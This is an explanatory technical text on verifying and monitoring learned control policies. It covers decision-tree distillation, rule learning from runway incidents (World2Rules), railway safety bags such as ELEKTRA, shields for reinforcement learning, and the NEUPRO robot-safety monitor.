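Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, kept the network. They trained teams of simulated drones to exchange messages and find targets on a 20-by-20 grid, then fitted a tree to each drone's network. With five drones, the trees had 97.9% fidelity to the networks. The PRISM model checker calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision within 200 steps, below their limit of 1%.

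To transfer this result to the networks, one can assume the worst about each disagreement. If the tree and the network disagree in a share d of steps, and any disagreement might cause a collision, then over 200 steps

collision probability with the network ≤ 0.003 + 200 × d

With d = 0.021, the limit is about 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Keeping the limit below 1% would require a fidelity of at least 99.9965%. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the limit is useless here and use simulation instead. The networks had a collision in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated missions. This is reasonable evidence that the networks are about as safe as the trees in the simulator, but it comes from testing the networks, so the proof about the trees adds little.

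Their second guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. PRISM could not handle all the drones at once, so the researchers used it to check them in pairs and represented the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated missions. They do not claim the resulting probability is a strict upper limit. The calculation also assumes the drones start at random positions, so a tightly clustered start might be more dangerous.

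No calculation inside a model can show that the model matches the world. On a wet road, the vehicle in the earlier example might brake at only 4 m/s² and need 50 m to stop. If a check gives a distance of 50.1 m, the vehicle continues to 40.1 m before braking and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof for the 50 m threshold is still valid, but it assumes a dry road. A sensor that overestimates distance by 2 m would also cause a crash, even on a dry road, because the true distance would be only 48.1 m when the sensor read 50.1 m.

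Engineers can make a proof less fragile by having it cover a range of conditions. With a threshold of 62 m, the vehicle stops in time for any deceleration of at least 4 m/s² and any sensor error up to 2 m. Engineers then have to show by measurement that the real brakes and sensors stay within those limits. The vehicle will also often brake earlier than necessary.

### Verifying the network directly

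Engineers can do without the first guarantee if they verify the network that will control the machine. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods for doing this into two groups. Step-wise methods check whether the network can choose an unsafe action anywhere in a given region of states. Multi-step methods check whether the network's actions can eventually lead to an unsafe state.

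Step-wise tools are much more mature and do not need a model of the environment. Exact checks take exponential time, so many of these tools reduce the computation by calculating approximate bounds on the output, and they split the region into smaller parts when the bounds are too wide. Finding all the states in which a network acts unsafely takes even longer. In one comparison in the survey, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds for a small collision-avoidance problem, while an approximate method found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds.

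Multi-step verification has to combine the network with the machine's motion. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the main difficulty is carrying a set of states through the network's nonlinear units. A tree only splits the set at its thresholds, but with a network the verifier usually has to enclose the possible outputs in a larger set. That larger set becomes the input for the next step, so the excess can grow until the proof fails. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods, so it is hard to tell how far these methods have advanced.

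If a program can list every state the machine can reach under the network's control, the network itself can be checked without a decision tree. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build this list by starting from the initial state, querying the network for its action, adding only the states that action can lead to, and repeating. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of an accident.

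Engineers can sometimes use a short argument about the machine to reduce the multi-step problem to a single step. For the braking vehicle, they have shown that braking at every distance up to 50 m is enough. They only need to prove that the network brakes at every distance from 0 to 50 m and every speed above zero up to 20 m/s, which a step-wise tool can do for a small network. They can then keep the network and avoid any performance loss from replacing it with a tree. If nobody can find such an argument, as in cart-pole, a tree makes the long calculation easier, though even for trees König and colleagues' proofs ended well before step 200.

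## Learning safety rules from data and enforcing them in operation

The proofs about braking vehicles and simulated drones start from a definition of danger that a person wrote, such as hitting an obstacle. For some systems, that definition is hard to write. At an airport with several runways, many combinations of landing, crossing and waiting aircraft are dangerous, and an expert who lists them from memory may forget some. A program can instead look for rules in records of accidents and normal traffic. These rules prevent accidents only if something enforces them while the system is running.

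### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. The statement to be learned is true in the positive examples and false in the negative ones, and the background knowledge consists of facts about each case. The learner searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one.

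Suppose an incident report describes aircraft A landing on runway 31L while aircraft B crosses it. A record of normal traffic shows aircraft C landing on 31L while aircraft D waits at the line in front of it. A and B are a positive example of a conflict, and C and D are a negative one. The learner might first try this rule:

IF Y is landing on runway R THEN X and Y are in conflict.

The rule is too general, because it also covers C and D. Another condition solves the problem:

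IF Y is landing on runway R AND X is crossing R THEN X and Y are in conflict.

X, Y and R are variables, so the rule applies to any two aircraft and any runway. A decision tree with a fixed list of inputs would need separate branches for each runway.

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of conditions, so a program that searches for rules has to discard many of them at once. Popper does this by learning from failures. If a set of rules covers a negative example, every more general set covers it too, so Popper skips those. If a set misses a positive example, Popper skips every more specific set, since those would miss it too.

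A strict learner rejects any rule that covers a negative example, so a single wrong fact can make it reject the correct rule. This would happen if the traffic record wrongly showed D crossing the runway. Amblard, Russo and Sin (2025) explain in *On Neuro-Symbolic AI for Abnormal Event Detection in Process Safety* that some newer programs tolerate such errors by looking for rules that fit as many examples as possible. They propose using these programs to learn the warning signs of accidents in chemical plants. Because plant records are hard to obtain and often incomplete or wrong, they recommend starting with a simulation of a single component.

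### World2Rules: learning from runway incidents

*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) applied inductive logic programming to runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. A language model converts incident and crash reports from a US Federal Aviation Administration database into facts such as "B is crossing 31L". A second model, which can interpret images, does the same for pictures of normal airport traffic. Experts fix the vocabulary in advance, with 13 predicates, or types of statement, ten of which describe aircraft and runways. None of them expresses speed, distance or time.

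Both models make mistakes, so World2Rules filters their output before it trusts any rule:

1. Check that the facts from each report or image are well formed and make sense. Discard the source after three failed attempts.
2. Pair each report with one normal scene and run Popper on the pair. Discard the pair if no rule can separate the two.
3. Add the remaining pairs one at a time, learning all the rules again each time. Keep a new pair only if some set of rules fits everything accepted so far. Otherwise, remove examples from the pair until one does, or discard the pair.
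4. Delete every rule that covers less than a fifth as many positive examples as the best rule.

The third step treats the pairs it processes first as more reliable. The program starts in chronological order and tries random orders if it has to discard too many pairs. It can also discard a real accident as an error. For example, if an accident differed from normal traffic only in the speed of one aircraft, the two have identical descriptions in this vocabulary, so no rule can separate them.

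Like the other filters that delete rarely used rules, the fourth step can remove rules about unusual accidents. If the best rule covers 100 reports, the step deletes a rule that covers only 19 of them. Wang and colleagues prove that the rules fit every accepted example before this step and that deleting rules cannot create false alarms on those examples, but deletion can cause missed hazards.

The test set had 44 conflicts and 44 safe examples from 38 scenarios, 28 of them real. Wang and colleagues wrote the facts for these scenarios by hand, so the test measured the quality of the rules, not how well the models read reports or images. World2Rules learned 15 rules from 300 reports and reached an F1 score of 94.0%. GPT-4o, a language model, scored 70.4% when it wrote rules directly from the reports. A single run of Popper on all the extracted facts, without the second and third steps, scored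 50.8%.

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of hazards that the rules find:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a safety-related system, the number of missed hazards is more informative than F1. World2Rules had a precision of 100% and a recall of 88.6%, so it raised no false alarms but missed 5 of the 44 conflicts. A rule set that found all 44 but raised six false alarms would have a slightly lower F1 score, 93.6%, although most safety engineers would prefer it. The single run of Popper also raised no false alarms, but its score implies that it found only 15 conflicts.

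Recall was only 36.4% with 10 reports and improved with more. Even with 300 reports, the sample of conflicts is so small that the true share of missed hazards could plausibly be between about 5% and 24%, if the test cases are typical.

Wang and colleagues also wrote rules by hand to check that the vocabulary could describe every scenario. These rules classified the whole test set correctly. Comparing them with World2Rules is unfair if, as seems likely, the researchers could see the test cases while writing the rules. But the result shows that the vocabulary was sufficient, so the five misses by World2Rules came from the learning process.

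A learned rule can also be hard to apply. One of the 15 rules signals a conflict when an aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing. A controller may safely let an aircraft cross while the next arrival is still several kilometres away. Whether the rule raises an alarm in that case depends on when the perception system starts labelling the arrival as "landing", which the rule does not specify.

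### Deriving rules from laws and safety principles

Rules learned from accident reports can only cover accidents that have happened. Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, start from goals instead. A language model takes a driving goal, such as merging into heavy traffic, and lists the conditions for achieving it. The model then merges overlapping conditions, translates them into logic, and judges which are necessary and which combinations are sufficient. It refers to a set of German traffic laws and a set of physical principles, such as limits on friction. The researchers extended both sets with ChatGPT.

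Before a rule enters the knowledge base, a second stage would check that it is well formed, does not contradict existing rules and preserves required safety properties. Each rule also stays linked to the goal and principles behind it, which would help a reviewer understand why it is there.

The results cover only the first stage, in two driving scenarios, and contain significant errors. For merging, the model reduced eight conditions to four and classified two of them as individually necessary. It then listed all four as conditions without which merging is impossible. Rehan and colleagues explain that some conditions become necessary only in combination, but each of the four sets contains a single condition. For keeping a constant speed on a highway, one supposedly sufficient set omits the condition that the road is free of obstacles, so a car that relied on it could keep its speed while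 approaching a stopped lorry.

Two of the translated rules are equally doubtful:

1. IF traffic is not dense THEN the distances in front and behind are safe.
2. IF the distances in front and behind are safe AND the vehicle is not changing lanes THEN it does not collide.

Both rules are well formed, and they do not contradict each other. An inference engine that chains them concludes, without measuring any distance, that a car in light traffic cannot collide as long as it stays in its lane. A consistency check would show that the first rule is wrong only if the knowledge base also contained a counterexample, such as two cars driving 2 metres apart on an otherwise empty road. Rehan and colleagues have not yet tested their second stage, so it is not known whether it would detect such a rule.

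### The safety bag and the ELEKTRA interlocking

A safety bag is a separate monitor that checks each command from the main controller and blocks the unsafe ones. It can be much simpler than the controller because it does not have to decide what the system should do. If it can reliably block every dangerous command, the safety case can focus on the monitor, and the controller can be a program that could not meet a high safety integrity level on its own.

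Railway engineers adopted this idea early. An interlocking controls signals and points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another) so that trains cannot receive conflicting routes. In 1985, the company that became Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that the first one went into operation in 1989 and about 15 were running by 1995.

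*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a safety module for ELEKTRA, meant to guarantee the system's safety. Its checks were if-then rules, and the prototype was to have 100 to 200 of them. Such a rule might forbid a green signal unless all the points on the route are locked, or forbid moving the points while a train is on them. The installed systems may have used a different number of rules.

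ELEKTRA runs three identical copies of its computing at once, so that a broken component does not stop the railway. But the copies share every design mistake, so ELEKTRA also has two channels with different designs, and a mistake in one should not appear in the other.

Programs written separately can still share faults. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of a missile-launch program from the same specification. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people tend to make similar mistakes. In another experiment, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. All the remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements, and two of these faults appeared in two of the three programs.

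Suppose a controller issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 requests and its monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an unsafe command gets through once in 10 million requests. But if a tenth of the controller's errors come from a requirement missing from both the controller and the monitor's rules, an unsafe command gets through about once in 100,000 requests, 100 times as often.

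Bishop nevertheless considers interlockings a good use for diverse software, because their requirements are well established and their inputs are mostly yes-or-no values. However, two correct programs may disagree. If two trains are waiting for the same track, either can safely go first, so the programs may choose different trains. A safety bag avoids this because it only checks whether the proposed choice is safe.

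The monitor also has to respond in time. The prototype used a rule language called OPS83. Engineers at Alcatel Austria had found most such languages too slow for urgent tasks and developed their own, PAMELA. In *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988) mention that the company was using PAMELA for a system with hundreds of rules that monitored a railway station, but they do not identify the system as ELEKTRA.

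PAMELA stores which conditions of each rule already hold, so it does not have to recheck every rule after each change. Urgent rules can also interrupt others. For example, if a set of points fails while an ordinary rule is updating several records, an alarm rule can fire after the current update instead of waiting for the rest. In one benchmark, PAMELA was about twice as fast as OPS83. But a high average speed does not guarantee a response by a deadline, because response time depends on how many facts match the rules. In *Frontiers in Run-Time Prediction for the Production-System Paradigm*, Barachini (1994) still called unpredictable response times a major obstacle to using expert systems in real-time control.

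### Shields for learned policies

A shield enforces safety rules on a reinforcement learning policy, as a safety bag does on a conventional controller. Before each step, it removes the actions that would break a rule, and the learned policy chooses among the rest. Another version lets the policy choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

A shield has to check more than one step ahead. The vehicle in the previous section drives at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and checks the distance every 0.5 seconds. A shield that forbids only actions that cause a collision before the next check will let the vehicle carry on until it is a few metres from the obstacle. At 5 m, both braking and carrying on end in a collision, so no permitted action remains.

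To prevent this, a program can work backward through a model of the system:

1. Mark all the states in which an accident has happened.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no new states to mark.

The shield then permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. Every unmarked state has at least one such action, because otherwise the program would have marked it. At 20 m/s, the vehicle needs 40 m to stop, so the program marks every distance below 40 m. The shield therefore forbids carrying on at less than 50 m but still allows braking. The same 50 m threshold makes the one-question decision tree safe, but the shield can enforce it on an unverified network.

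The list of permitted actions can still become empty in operation, for example when an obstacle appears 30 m ahead, the road is wet, or two rules conflict. If the shield then rejects every action, the vehicle may continue with its last command and hit the obstacle at 20 m/s. Full braking would reduce the impact speed to 10 m/s and the impact energy to a quarter. Designers therefore need to specify a fallback for states in which every action breaks a rule, and to decide which rule to break first. The fallback depends on the system, because a railway can usually set its signals to red but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

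Some shields use probabilities instead of strict prohibitions. They multiply the policy's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the products to add up to 1. This leaves an action to choose unless every action is certainly unsafe, but it weakens the protection. For example, if a driving policy carries on with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, and carrying on is safe with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 0.99, the products are 0.18 and 0.099. After rescaling, the vehicle still carries on about 65% of the time.

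Training behind a shield can also make a policy depend on it. If the shield replaces every dangerous action without a penalty, training does not teach the network to avoid those actions. If engineers later remove the shield or change its rules, the policy may be much less safe than its record suggests.

### A correct rule with wrong inputs

Suppose a rule blocks a robot's movement if five conditions are all true, and that the robot perceives each condition correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one condition is wrong is

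1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

When the hazard is present, all five conditions are true, and a single error stops the rule from firing. The robot therefore misses about one hazard in 20, even though the rule is correct.

A more cautious rule would let the robot move only if it confirmed five safety conditions. A single error would then usually cause a needless stop. If exactly one condition was false, the robot would move by mistake only if it misread that condition and read the other four correctly, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 1%. However, the robot would also stop in 4.9% of the situations in which all five conditions held.

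Real errors are rarely independent. Fog on a camera, for example, can affect all the conditions at once. If each of the five conditions has a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error ranges from 1%, if the errors always coincide, to 5%, if they never do. Coinciding errors make the first rule miss fewer hazards, but they undermine any design that relies on one condition to compensate for a mistake in another.

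*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NEUPRO, which learns to recognize the conditions in expert-written rules. One program finds the objects in an image, and a small neural network estimates how true each relevant statement is. If "the robot is holding scissors" has a value of 0.9 and "the scissors are close to a person" has a value of 0.8, NEUPRO multiplies them to get 0.72 for the rule that this combination is unsafe. For "not", it subtracts the value from 1, and for "or", it uses a smooth approximation of the largest value.

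These operations let training pass an error in the verdict back through the rule to the network, as backpropagation passes errors through layers. People therefore only have to label whether a scene satisfies each rule, not every condition in every image. However, one such label leaves some doubt about which condition was wrong. If the scene with the scissors was safe, training lowers both values, even if the robot was holding scissors and only the distance was wrong. Other images have to correct this, and if two conditions always occur together, the labels cannot separate them. The driving system that learned to label pedestrians as red lights had the same problem.

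Multiplication also gives long rules lower values. Seven conditions with a value of 0.9 each give 0.48, so a rule that fires above 0.5 would not fire even though each condition is probably true.

Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on images of real robots in seven tasks, such as recognising that a robot is pointing a knife at someone. It was 92% to 100% accurate on the separate tasks and 92% accurate on all seven combined. Black-box classifiers trained separately for each task scored 79% to 98%. Two general models that interpret images and text scored no more than 55% on the combined tasks, even when their instructions included the rules. The tests were small, with only five images for each condition when the researchers measured perception directly.

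Another test checked whether the systems could tell when the same position is safe for one object and unsafe for another. A cup above a laptop is unsafe, for example, but a towel is not. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| System | Hard object above laptop (unsafe) | Soft object above laptop (safe) | Sharp object near person (unsafe) | Other object near person (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
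| NEUPRO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5 with rules | 36 | 76 | 60 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 64 | 32 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 with rules | 56 | 44 | 84 | 40 |

Without the rules, Qwen3.5 called almost everything safe, so it missed nearly every hazard even though its average accuracy was about 50%. DeepSeek-VL2 more often called safe scenes unsafe and would have stopped the robot needlessly in most of them.

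NEUPRO can show which rule and conditions led to a warning, so a person can see, for example, that it misidentified a spoon as scissors. It gives no such explanation when it misses an object, because if the first program does not detect the scissors, NEUPRO has no statement about them to evaluate and the scene appears safe. It also evaluates a single still image, so it cannot determine whether a cup is about to fall.

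### Missing rules and false blocks

A monitor that blocks only what its rules forbid will permit any danger its rules don't cover. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that NEUPRO may overlook a violation if the relevant rule is missing or if the knowledge base does not record that an object is sharp.

The logic itself can hide such gaps. Amblard and colleagues describe negation as failure, a convention in which a program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. The rule "IF the track is not occupied THEN permit the train" then lets a train proceed when the track sensor is dead, because the program has no proof that the track is occupied. If the rule instead requires positive evidence, as in "IF a working sensor shows that the track is clear THEN permit the train", a dead sensor stops the train, so missing knowledge causes a delay instead of an accident.

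Delays also do harm, and can make operation less safe. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor blocks 95% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones. For every dangerous command it stops, it blocks about 105 safe ones. Operators who see this will learn to override the monitor, and may do so even when it has blocked a dangerous command. On a railway, staff may authorise a train to pass a signal that the interlocking has not cleared, and the train then runs without the interlocking's protection.

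World2Rules raised no false alarms in 44 safe examples, but that sample is only large enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 6.6%. At that upper limit, applying the rules to 1,000 safe pairs of aircraft a day would produce about 66 false alarms daily.

The loss calculation for shutting down a pump also applies to a monitor. If an accident is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, the monitor should block a command whenever the probability of an accident exceeds about 0.01%. By the rule of three, confirming that a monitor keeps to this limit would take about 30,000 independent permitted commands without an accident.

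Engineers can reduce false blocks by recording each one and asking an expert whether the rule was too strict or the perception was wrong. A missing rule leaves no such record because the monitor permits the unsafe command, so engineers may not notice the omission until it causes an accident. To find missing rules, they have to examine commands the monitor permitted, for example by having experts review near misses or by running the system in a simulator that detects accidents without using the monitor's rules.
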